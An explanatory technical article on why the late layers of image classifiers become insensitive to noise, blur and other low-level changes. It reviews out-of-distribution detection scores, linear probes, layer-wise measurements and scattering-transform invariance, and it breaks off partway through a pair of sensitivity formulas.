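# Why the deep layers of image classifiers stop registering changes in low-level image statistics

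## What it means for a layer to be blind to a change in the input

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "car" or "tumour". It works in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its features, and passes them on. Two pictures of the same car can differ in brightness, colour balance, sharpness or sensor noise. The early layers of a typical classifier respond differently to the two pictures, but the last layers often return almost the same features for both. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this. The answer matters in practice because much of the software for flagging unfamiliar pictures uses only the last layers.

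*ConwayNet* (2026) gives a common recipe for adding simulated sensor noise to a photograph. The recipe scales every pixel value to between 0 and 1, adds an independent draw from a bell curve to each value in each colour channel, and clips the result to the same range. At a standard deviation of 0.08, the mildest of the paper's nine settings, the typical disturbance is about 20 of the 255 brightness steps, and the road surface in a photograph of a street looks grainy. An early layer might contain a filter that detects edges by subtracting each pixel from its neighbour. On clean, smooth asphalt the filter returns roughly 0, but on the noisy copy it returns random values with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the two pictures are easy to tell apart. A unit in a late layer draws on a much larger area. If it simply averaged a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, most of the noise in those 1,024 values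 would cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 0.0025.

Late layers in real networks do more than average, and noise does not always fade before reaching them. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) reports tests in which noise of 1% to 10% of the pixel range disturbed the last layer more than any other layer examined. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the features of clean and noisy pictures in ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, diverged as the noise grew. The same network correctly labelled only 39.2% of pictures in ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The label is computed from the last layer's features, so noise that changes the label must also change those features. The puzzle therefore concerns changes mild enough to leave the label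 the same, and even then the layer is blind only to a degree.

### Nuisances and shifts

A nuisance is a property of the input that varies independently of the label, such as brightness, blur or sensor noise. A covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), that leaves the classes and the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

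A semantic shift occurs when inputs belong to a class that was absent from training. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested both covariate and semantic shifts against Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They used foggy versions of the scenes for the covariate shift and unfamiliar road hazards, in conditions that matched the originals, for the semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can show both at once. For example, photographs of house numbers show both shifts when the classifier was trained only on animals and vehicles.

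An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different distribution than the training data, whatever kind of shift causes the difference. The noisy street photograph is OOD only because of covariate shift.

### From features to a decision

The penultimate layer is the last layer of features. A final linear classifier uses these features to compute one number per class, called a logit, and the logits determine the label. Most of the measurements below start from either the penultimate-layer features or the logits.

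A linear probe tests whether a given property can be recovered from a layer's features with a linear model. The experimenter freezes the network, records the features of many clean and noisy pictures, fits a linear model to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on held-out pictures. Both groups should show the same scenes, or the probe may separate them by content instead of noise. The probe learns from labelled examples of the shift, which a deployed detector usually lacks, so the detector has to rely on a general score of how unusual an input is.

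The kNN distance is one such score. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale each penultimate feature vector to length one and measure the distance from a new input's vector to the k-th nearest training vector. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

The Mahalanobis distance instead runs from the input to the nearest class mean, in units of the training spread in each direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write its square in a form that shows how it works:

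$$\Delta^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the input's offset along the i-th principal direction of the training features, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training data in that direction. A small offset contributes a lot in directions where the training data vary little.

Two other scores use the logits $f_c(x)$. The maximum-softmax score is the largest class probability, $\max_c e^{f_c(x)} / \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, and a low value suggests an OOD input. The energy score is $-\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$, and a high value suggests an OOD input. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax score. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where this matters. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave softmax scores of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 to a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and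 −7.11.

If a linear map computes ten logits from the 512 features of the penultimate layer, the logits depend on at most ten independent directions in feature space. The features can change along the remaining directions, of which there are at least 502, without changing any logit.

Researchers evaluate detectors with two metrics. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. A lower FPR95 is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

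### Erased, entangled or swamped

"The layer is blind to noise" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The information may be *erased*, so that no decoder could recover it. Many networks contain units that return 0 for every negative input. If noise moves such a unit's input from −1.0 to −0.5, the output is 0 both times, and later layers cannot recover the difference from that unit. For a whole layer, erasure means that clean and noisy pictures produce the same distribution of features. The formal measure is mutual information, which *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) describes as the improvement in prediction available to the best possible predictor. A single decoder that beats chance on new pictures refutes erasure. Failed decoders only make erasure more likely, because no experiment can try every predictor,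 so proving it requires an argument about the network itself.

A layer may contain information about the change in an *entangled* form that a linear probe cannot use. Suppose a feature is 0 in clean pictures, and noise raises it to +0.5 in half of them and lowers it to −0.5 in the other half. The average stays at 0, and no weighted sum of features separates clean pictures from noisy ones, but squaring the feature does. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which carry full information about an opponent's plans but are useless to a reader without the key. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to linear predictors and shows that a layer can hold plenty of information but little that such a predictor can use. To establish entanglement, an experimenter needs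 to show that a linear probe performs at chance while a nonlinear decoder trained on the same features performs well above chance.

The information may also be readable but *swamped*, meaning that a linear probe can easily recover it while a distance score barely changes. In that case, the probe has a high AUROC and the detector a low one. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) measured such gaps on features that summarise how a network responds when the experimenter disables parts of it. Across 19 settings, many of them text or scanned documents, a supervised linear probe reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. The best unsupervised detector's AUROC was lower by 0.001 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures, and by 0.29 in the hardest text case.

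A faulty benchmark can produce the same pattern. Balachandran first recorded a perfect 1.000 for the reader and 0.326 for one of the detectors on a set of documents. Balachandran then found that the supposedly unknown class had been in the training data. After that class was deleted and the models were retrained, the detector scored 0.911.

Published claims sometimes conflate these meanings. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a linear "oracle" on the penultimate features of both normal and OOD pictures, and treated its errors as ones that no feature-based method could avoid. That conclusion is too strong, because a linear oracle would also fail if the information were present but entangled.

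The three conditions also can't be ranked from worse to better. A linear probe picks up a change in the average but can miss a change in the spread, so it performs at chance in the example of the feature pushed to +0.5 or −0.5. A Mahalanobis distance would easily catch that shift if clean pictures stayed close to 0. Kamoi and Kobayashi observed something similar in a real network, where OOD inputs spread more widely than normal ones even along directions in which the training data hardly vary.

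### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two features, each measured from its training average and normally distributed. The first separates the classes and has a standard deviation of 10. The second reflects a nuisance, such as the noise level, and has a standard deviation of 0.1. A shift then adds 0.5 to the second feature of every picture.

A typical normal input is at (10, 0), a Euclidean distance of 10 from the average. The shift moves it to (10, 0.5), at a distance of √100.25, or about 10.01. Normal inputs differ from one another by several units, so a change of 0.01 is too small to notice. The Mahalanobis distance divides each offset by the spread in its own direction. The nuisance offset becomes 0.5/0.1, or five standard deviations, and the squared distance of the typical input rises from 1 to 26.

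| Score | Average for normal inputs | Average after the shift | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 100.01 | 100.26 | 0.503 | 95% |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 27 | 0.999 | under 1% |
| Linear probe on the nuisance feature | 0 | 0.5 | above 0.999 | under 0.1% |

A Mahalanobis detector easily picks up the shift, but in a Euclidean detector on the same features, larger variation in the other features hides it. If the final classifier gives the nuisance feature no weight, the softmax and energy scores do not change.

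The kNN distance is also Euclidean, and its result depends on how densely the training data fill the space. With two features and 50,000 training points, neighbours are so close that a shift of 0.5 stands out. A ten-class network can need nine directions to separate its classes. With a standard deviation of 10 along each of them, the 50th nearest neighbour of even the most central point is about 11 units away, and the same shift adds roughly 0.01 to that distance.

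The Mahalanobis distance can miss a shift when a layer has many features. If the layer has 512 independent features instead of two and the shift is unchanged, the squared distance of a normal input averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32, and the shift adds only 25. The AUROC drops from 0.999 to about 0.71, although a linear probe would detect the shift as well as before. Li and colleagues found a comparable effect in four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they kept only the directions most useful for a particular OOD dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. However, they needed the OOD data to choose those directions, and in the case they illustrate, directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others.

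Real features resemble the example in one respect. Kamoi and Kobayashi took the 512 penultimate features of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and ordered their principal directions by variance. A classifier restricted to the first nine directions was right 94.1% of the time, the same as with all 512, while one restricted to the other 503 was right 20.5% of the time. But the Mahalanobis distance detected house numbers better on directions 10 to 512, with an AUROC of 94.05%, than on the first nine, with 88.09%. Plain Euclidean distance scored 89.33%. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in content as well as appearance, so the experiment does not isolate a nuisance.

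Shifts do not always fall in the low-variance directions. In four settings that Balachandran examined closely, 86% to 94% of the OOD signal lay in the tenth of directions with the largest variance. There the Mahalanobis distance put up to a quarter of its weight on directions with almost no signal. The comparison by Sun and colleagues on a single CIFAR-10 network has examples of both kinds of shift. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 9% of house numbers as normal, while kNN accepted 28%. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 84% of the pictures and kNN accepted 48%.

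### Why the last layer is the one to explain

There are three explanations for this blindness. The first is that invariance builds up layer by layer, as each stage of filtering and pooling removes a little more of the variation that is irrelevant to the label. The second, the information bottleneck account, is that training on labels favours features that keep what predicts the label and discard the rest. The third is neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the features of all images in a class move towards a single point. These explanations do not all predict the same kind of blindness. A bottleneck taken to its limit would erase all information about the change, whereas an incomplete collapse can leave a small offset that a probe can still detect.

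Whether a detector on the penultimate layer can be repaired depends on whether the signal is swamped, entangled or erased. A swamped signal needs a better score, and an entangled one needs a nonlinear detector. If the signal is erased, no score computed from that layer will help, and the detector has to use earlier layers or a network trained differently. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, note that most methods use only the final layers. When they attached a separate detector to each layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the detectors on early layers responded mainly to colour and texture, and those on late layers to objects and scenes.

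A detector for models trained on medical images can fail to flag even handwritten digits as abnormal. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports an FPR95 of 53% in this test, meaning that the detector passed more than half the digits as normal.

Moving the detector to an earlier layer does not always solve the problem. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) got their best results from early layers on microscope images of tissue and from middle layers on brain scans, though their models learned from pairs of images and text rather than from class labels. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) reports that the best layer varies even with the type of artefact in a medical image, and a detector's designer will seldom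 know that type in advance.

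## What layer-by-layer measurements show

Wang and colleagues found that detectors on the early layers of their CIFAR-10 classifier tended to catch unusual colours and textures, while detectors on the last layers tended to miss them. This is what we would expect if the last layers carried no trace of low-level changes. Yet their scores for each layer also show that the last layer was the best single place for a detector.

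### Detectors at different depths

The classifier was VGG-16, a network with 13 filtering layers. Each layer had its own one-class support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary around the training features and scores how far a new input falls outside it. The OOD test set combined scenes, small photographs of objects, house numbers, close-ups of textures and plain blocks of colour. The table gives the AUROC of some of the detectors on this test set, for one network trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

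| Layer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 network | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

In the CIFAR-10 network, the first seven detectors caught most of the house numbers, textures and plain colours, and the last two caught most of the scenes and objects. The average therefore has two peaks, with a trough at the ninth layer. In the CIFAR-100 network, the third layer had the highest AUROC, although the last layer had a lower FPR95 (65% against 76%).

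The 0.38 at the twelfth layer is below chance, so the detector tended to rank OOD pictures as more normal than genuine CIFAR-100 pictures. It could not have done so consistently if the two groups had produced the same features. The layer still contained information that distinguished them, but scoring how unusual an input looks was the wrong way to extract it.

For the CIFAR-100 network, the maximum-softmax score, which uses only the final output, reached an AUROC of just 0.63 on plain blocks of colour. Taking the highest score from any of the 13 detectors raised this to 0.97. However, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the network together with its detectors, so its layers may differ from those of an ordinary classifier. All five OOD sets also mixed semantic shift with covariate shift.

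In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) averaged each filter's activity over the whole image and trained a one-class support vector machine on the averages. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, layer 13 gave the lowest detection error for all four out-of-distribution sets they tried. The best layer varied with the training data and the network, but it was always one of the low-level layers.

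Part of this result may come from how the pictures were shrunk. Wang and colleagues point out that several earlier papers, including this one, reduced large OOD pictures to 32 by 32 pixels by linear interpolation, which leaves jagged artefacts that make the pictures easy to detect. An early layer can readily pick up such artefacts. The artefacts cannot explain the result for house numbers, which are already 32 by 32 pixels. But when Wang and colleagues used a cleaner shrinking method and a set of scenes to choose one layer, the choice did not generalise well. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the chosen layer scored 0.86 on textures but 0.52, almost chance, on a different set of scenes.

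Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about single layers in *Mysteries of the Deep*. They compared seven families of large pretrained image models, with ImageNet as the normal data, and most of the models detected OOD pictures best at the final layer. Their result differs from that of Abdelzad and colleagues partly because of how they tested each layer. They trained nothing new, and passed every layer's features through the model's own final classifier or projection, which had been fitted to the last layer. A poor score at an early layer therefore shows that the final classifier can't use those features, but it is weak evidence of how well a detector fitted to that layer would do.

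Adding intermediate layers to the final one helped some models, most of all CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures. In one CLIP model, a combination of layers cut the FPR95 on textures from 57% to 26% but raised it on a set of scenes from 37% to 46%. For the same normal data, the best combinations were similar across OOD sets, but they changed when the normal data changed, so no fixed set of layers was best everywhere.

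These experiments all involve new kinds of content, but Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, looked at covariate shift alone. For each picture, they multiplied the weight of every connection in a dense layer, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, by the activity passing through that connection. They measured how far the resulting table lay from the average table for each class. They then used a statistical test to compare these distances for a batch of new pictures with those for the training data. Across several datasets and several types and intensities of shift, this test detected shifts better than the same test applied to the network's class probabilities, often by a wide margin.

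In these networks, some of the shift survived into the dense layers but was much harder to detect in the output. This is more consistent with the signal being masked than with it being removed. However, the test pools many images, so it can detect a shift too small to flag in any single image.

### Reading irrelevant features from a frozen network

Probes are better than detectors at telling swamped, entangled and erased signals apart. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made synthetic pictures, each showing one shape, and varied shape, texture and colour independently. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify the pictures by one of these properties. Each property had seven values, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. They then trained linear probes on the upper layers to read all three properties.

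Even untrained networks pass a good deal of information to their later layers, because random filters respond differently to red and blue. Probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. They were less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, but above chance for both.

Training the network made the probes more accurate at reading the property it had learned to classify, unless they were already at maximum accuracy. They became less accurate on the other two properties, but stayed above chance. The same happened with a second set of pictures, in which many copies of a small letter form a large one.

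In the untrained AlexNet, the probes' accuracy already fell from one fully connected layer to the next. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed two of these layers to 29 units each, and narrow layers can lose information whatever the network has learned. Training lowered the accuracy for irrelevant properties further, and learning explains only that additional drop.

These results rule out complete erasure, but the information that the probes could no longer read may be gone or merely entangled. In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Hermann and Lampinen gave a five-layer network strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half held an easy clue to the label, which a weighted sum can extract, and the second half held a hard clue, which depends on whether certain bits match. When the network relied on the easy clue, linear probes could not reliably read the hard one from the last hidden layer. Nonlinear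 decoders did little better, so there was little sign of entanglement.

Even so, a single bit from the unused half was still readable about 80% of the time. Both findings can be true because errors add up when bits are combined. If two bits are each readable with 80% accuracy and the errors are independent, a decoder that combines them will correctly tell whether they match only 68% of the time. A layer can therefore keep imprecise information about the raw input and still lose more complex properties that depend on exact combinations of input values.

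Irrelevant information can become easier to decode in the middle layers before it declines. In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which players report the direction of a central bird and ignore the surrounding birds, called flankers. For each of 75 players, they fitted a seven-layer network to the player's choices and response times. Linear decoders recovered the flankers' direction and the layout of the flock poorly from the first layers, well from the middle ones and less well towards the end. Their accuracy for the flock's position on the screen dropped only in the last layer, and only slightly.

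Each layer receives only what the previous one passes on, so the rise in decoding accuracy across the early layers cannot come from new information. The clearest example is the central bird's direction, which decoders read with 27% accuracy from the first layer, where chance is 25%, and with at least 97% from the fourth. The first layer must have contained the direction in an entangled form, which the next layers made accessible to a linear decoder. A low-level layer can therefore fully contain a property that a linear decoder can barely read from it.

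These networks may have kept track of the flankers because they imitated people, who are sometimes misled by them. So Jaffe and colleagues trained 75 more networks of the same design on the correct answers alone. Information about the flankers again increased through the early and middle layers. In the last two convolutional layers, decoders identified the flankers' direction about as accurately as in the first group, but the layout less accurately. The networks trained on correct answers were nevertheless just as accurate when the flankers pointed the wrong way.

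The geometry of the features may explain how a network can hold irrelevant information without acting on it. In the middle layers, the directions in feature space that encode the central bird lay close to those that encode the flankers. In later layers the two sets were closer to perpendicular, and more so in the networks trained on correct answers. Among the networks fitted to people, the alignment between the two sets predicted how much the flankers reduced accuracy, but how well a decoder could read the flankers' orientation did not. A linear decoder could still read that orientation from the features even though the output had become largely insensitive to it.

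### Changes that the last layers do register

Other measurements find the last layers among the most affected by a change in the input. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, ran ImageNet pictures through ResNet-50 under the corruptions of ImageNet-C, such as noise, blur and fog, and four extra ones. For every feature they compared the mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean pictures (s) with those on corrupted ones (t). One of their measures, for a single feature, comes to

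$$\widetilde{W}^2 = \frac{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{\sigma_s^2} + \left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}-1\right)^2$$

If corruption moves a feature's mean by half a standard deviation and widens its spread by 20%, the measure is 0.25 + 0.04, or 0.29. Averaged over all corruptions, the shift was largest in the first and the final layers, particularly where the network reduces the resolution of its feature maps. Two other distance measures gave broadly similar results, and stronger corruption generally produced a larger shift.

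ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by a mean and spread stored during training. At each stage, Schneider and colleagues replaced these stored values with ones from the corrupted pictures before measuring the next stage. The shift in the last layers is therefore what remained after they had corrected the layers below, which makes this result stronger than it may seem. They suggest that the early shift reflects superficial changes such as brightness and contrast, and the late shift more "high-level" changes.

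The measure averages over 50,000 images, so other variation may still hide the shift in any single image. But it shows that information about the corruption reaches the last layers, which is evidence against the idea that the network erases it.

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, found more sensitivity in the penultimate layer than in the layers before it. One of their datasets, CelebA, consists of photographs of faces, which they divided by hair colour and gender. Some combinations, such as blond men, are rare in training. For each group and layer they computed

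$$\text{sensitivity} = \left|1 - \frac{d(\text{train},\text{test})}{d(\text{train},\text{train})}\right|$$

where d is the mean squared distance between pairs of pictures from the same group. A score of 0 means that test pictures lie as far from the training pictures as the training pictures lie from one another. For rare groups, the score was much higher in the penultimate layer than in the intermediate layers. For common groups the separation was smaller.

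This score makes the penultimate layer look more sensitive for two reasons. First, it compares training pictures with new ones, so it will rise if the network has memorised its few examples of a rare group, even when the new pictures look no different. Second, it measures the shift relative to the spread within the group. Suppose a shift moves every test picture's features by 2 units, which adds 4 to the mean squared distance. If the mean squared distance between training pictures in the group is 200, the score is 4/200, or 0.02. If a later layer has packed them more tightly, reducing that distance to 2, the same movement gives a score of 2. Uselis and Oh found that classes were packed most tightly in the penultimate layer, for both clean and corrupted pictures.

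A second measurement avoids the memorisation problem. Uselis and Oh compared clean and corrupted validation images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured how much each feature's distribution changed. The change was fairly similar across layers, though generally a little smaller in the intermediate layers than in the last. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer removes more of the corruption than the one before, but the difference is too small to show that the last layer is exceptionally sensitive.

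### When late layers respond

The two sets of results could fit together if late layers respond to a change for what it does to the evidence about the class. They would ignore a nuisance that leaves this evidence intact. They would respond when the change damages the evidence, or when the property that changed had gone along with the label in training. (Such a property was not strictly a nuisance during training, but becomes one if the association breaks.)

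Schneider and colleagues' results are consistent with the claim about damage. The shift in the features, averaged over all layers, rose and fell with the error rate. Within a single type of corruption, a straight line fitted to the shift predicted the network's accuracy to within one or two percentage points on average. Benz and colleagues' finding that the features of clean and noisy images diverge as noise grows is also consistent with the claim. But stronger corruption changes the image more in every respect, so almost any measure of change would rise with the errors.

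Much of the loss of accuracy also arises inside the network. Replacing the stored means and spreads with values computed from the corrupted pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%, with no change to the learned weights. The network classifies about 76% of clean pictures correctly, so the correction recovered almost a third of the loss. In the pictures it recovered, the evidence about the class was still present, but the features had shifted so that the later layers could not classify them correctly.

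Uselis and Oh found support for this reading when they trained linear probes to name the object in corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from the frozen features of a ResNet-18. The probes were right 75.7% of the time at the sixth of eight layers, but only 70.3% at the eighth. Nonlinear decoders were right 71.0% of the time at the eighth layer, so little of the drop comes from information that is still present but that a linear probe can't read. The layers ranked the same in a separate test that gave each one the same number of features. On clean pictures, the object was generally easiest to identify at or near the last layer. The final layers seem to discard information that would help classify corrupted pictures because it isn't needed for clean ones.

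The evidence for the part about association with the label is weaker. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often a second property matched the one that defined the label, from 10% of pictures (no association) to 90%. The networks suppressed the second property to about the same extent over most of this range, and it became slightly easier to read than in an untrained network only at 90%. Even when shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, AlexNet kept colour but represented shape less clearly in some upper layers than it had before training.

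Ease of extraction appears to matter as much as reliability. In the experiment with strings of bits, the network came to prefer the easy clue, which was right 80% of the time, over the hard clue, which was right 90% of the time. This could help explain the results on faces if gender is easier to extract than hair colour. The sensitivity score does not test this, because it shows that new pictures from rare groups land far from the training pictures but does not identify which property put them there. Results from probes trained on the original CelebA data are at least compatible with such a shortcut. The probes' accuracy on the group they classified worst was 56% from the penultimate layer and 82% from the best intermediate layer, which Uselis and Oh chose using held-out data containing all the groups.

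A sharper test of the damage hypothesis would increase the strength of one corruption in small steps on the same pictures, and track pictures that stay correctly classified separately from those that become misclassified. If late layers respond only to damaged evidence, their features for the first group should barely change until the label is about to change. Schneider and colleagues varied corruption strength but averaged over both groups, and Uselis and Oh used only the strongest of the five levels.

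## Invariance built up layer by layer

The idea that each layer removes a little more of an unwanted change has a firm mathematical basis for changes that move parts of a picture around. Noise and blur do not simply fade from layer to layer, and the same mathematics helps explain why noise behaves differently.

### A shifted digit and a stretched one

Let x(u) be the brightness of a picture at position u, and let Φ(x) be the features that a network computes from it. Shifting the picture by c gives a new picture, $L_c x(u) = x(u-c)$. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, call a representation invariant to shifts if

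$$\Phi(L_c x) = \Phi(x)$$

A representation is equivariant if its features move along with the picture:

$$\Phi(L_c x) = L_c\,\Phi(x)$$

Shifting a picture of a handwritten 7 three pixels to the right leaves an invariant representation unchanged, but moves the values in an equivariant representation three places to the right. Convolutional layers are equivariant except near the picture's edges, because they apply the same small filter at every position.

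Stretching the 7 moves its points by different amounts, so the displacement becomes a function τ(u) and the new picture is $L_\tau x(u) = x(u-\tau(u))$. A representation is stable to small deformations if, for some constant C,

$$\|\Phi(L_\tau x) - \Phi(x)\| \le C\,\|x\|\,\sup_u |\nabla\tau(u)|$$

The gradient ∇τ measures how far neighbouring points move relative to each other. It is 0 for a pure shift, so a stable representation is also invariant to shifts. It is 0.05 for a 5% stretch and 0.1 for a 10% stretch, so the 10% stretch allows the features to change by twice as much.

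Features should not be exactly invariant to stretching, because a chain of small deformations can change what a picture shows. *Bayesian Scattering* (2026) illustrates this, and Bruna and Mallat give the example of a 1 that turns into a 7. If none of the small steps changed the features, the 1 and the 7 would have the same features and no classifier could separate them.

Invariance to shifts doesn't guarantee stability either. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, and shifting the picture leaves the strength of every wave unchanged. But *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) shows that rescaling a picture by a fraction s moves a wave of frequency ξ by sξ, which can be arbitrarily large at high frequencies. If s is 1%, stripes that repeated 100 times across the picture now repeat 99 times, which makes them a different wave in the Fourier transform, while broad stripes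 that repeated five times barely change.

### How a layer loses track of position

A convolutional network becomes approximately invariant by repeating a few simple operations, which *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (Mallat, 2016) analyses one by one. The table shows their effect on a row of eight pixels that contains a bright bar, and on the same row with the bar one pixel further right. The filter subtracts the value of each pixel's left neighbour from the pixel's own value, the rectifier replaces negative values with 0, and pooling averages each half of the row.

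| Step | Original row | Bar moved by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0 0 5 5 5 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 5 5 5 0 0 |
| Filter | 0 0 5 0 0 −5 0 0 | 0 0 0 5 0 0 −5 0 |
| Rectifier | 0 0 5 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 5 0 0 0 0 |
| Pooling | 1.25, 0 | 1.25, 0 |

The pooled outputs are identical. But if the bar moves one pixel further, its left edge crosses into the second half of the row and the output becomes 0 and 1.25. A later layer that averages the two halves would tolerate that shift too, so stacking layers widens the range of shifts that a network tolerates. If five successive stages each halve the resolution, neighbouring positions in the last feature map are 32 pixels apart in the picture.

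Pooling would be useless without the rectifier, because the rises and falls in brightness cancel in any row that begins and ends dark. The raw filter output therefore averages 0 over the whole row, whether the row contains one bar, three bars or none.

Other nonlinearities remove phase, the position of a repeating pattern within its cycle. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard neuroscience model that squares the responses of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart and adds them. If the responses to stripes at phase θ are cos θ and sin θ, the sum is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 wherever the stripes lie.

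A network needs different operations to cancel changes in brightness and contrast. Adding 2 to every pixel, including those beyond the edge of the row, leaves the filter's output unchanged because the filter takes differences. Doubling the contrast doubles the pooled values to 2.5 and 0. A layer can undo this through local normalisation, which divides each value by the activity around it. For instance, dividing by the mean of the two pooled values gives 2 and 0 at either contrast.

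In a trained network, batch normalisation applies the same stored values to every picture, so a change in one picture's contrast passes through it. Any tolerance of contrast has to come from the rest of the network.

### The scattering transform

Mallat's scattering transform achieves invariance without any learning. Its filters are wavelets, short wave packets whose sizes and orientations are fixed in advance. Each layer filters its input with a wavelet ψ, takes the absolute value and passes the result on. The transform also averages the result at each layer over a window φ about $2^J$ pixels wide, and these averages are its output. At the second layer, the output is

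$$S_J x = \big|\,|x \star \psi_1| \star \psi_2\,\big| \star \phi_{2^J}$$

where ⋆ stands for sliding a filter across the picture. Mallat proved that a smooth deformation τ changes the output of a network with m layers by at most about

$$C\,m\,\|x\|\left(2^{-J}\sup_u|\tau(u)| + \sup_u|\nabla\tau(u)|\right)$$

The first term in the brackets covers displacement. A shift of three pixels contributes 3/8 if the window is eight pixels wide, but only 3/128 if it is 128 pixels wide. The second term covers stretching, and a wider window does not reduce it.

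Averaging the pixels would also give invariance, but it would lose nearly all the detail. The scattering transform recovers much of that detail by filtering each response again before averaging it. Bruna and Mallat measured how much of the energy in object photographs each layer captured. With the widest averaging window, the first layer captured 73%, the second 22% and the third 4%. They also compared two textures made of the same waves in the same strengths. The first-layer outputs were almost the same, but the second-layer outputs clearly differed.

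Sensor noise is a texture, so a representation that distinguishes textures may also register noise. For a set of texture photographs, Bruna and Mallat found that the random variation in the outputs fell from 85% of the signal's energy with the narrowest window to 2.5% with the widest. With noise, the outputs settle above 0 because taking the absolute value prevents positive and negative values from cancelling. A wider window should therefore make the noise level easier to read.

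*Bayesian Scattering* describes the responses inside the transform as stable to additive noise. This is compatible with the argument above, because stability only limits the effect of noise. Bruna and Mallat show that noise changes the features by no more than it changes the pixels, so the features can still change detectably.

### What training adds

Ordinary classifiers learn their filters, and their architecture alone doesn't make them fully invariant to shifts. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained a small module to predict how far across a picture each location lay. The rank correlation between predicted and true position was 0.74 with features from VGG-16, 0.93 with features from ResNet-152, and 0.01 with raw pixels.

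The module did even better on a blank white picture, so it can't have relied on what the picture showed. Islam and colleagues traced the position information to zero-padding, the border of zeros that networks add around a picture before filtering it. But they removed the final average-pooling layer and combined features from five depths, so their result is only weak evidence of how much position information reaches the penultimate layer.

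Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, looked at what training changes. They used two measures of a layer's sensitivity. D is its sensitivity to a slight random warp τ, and G is its sensitivity to white noise η that alters the pixels by the same amount:

$$D = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(\tau(x)) - f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|^2}, \qquad G = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\eta) - f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|^2}$$

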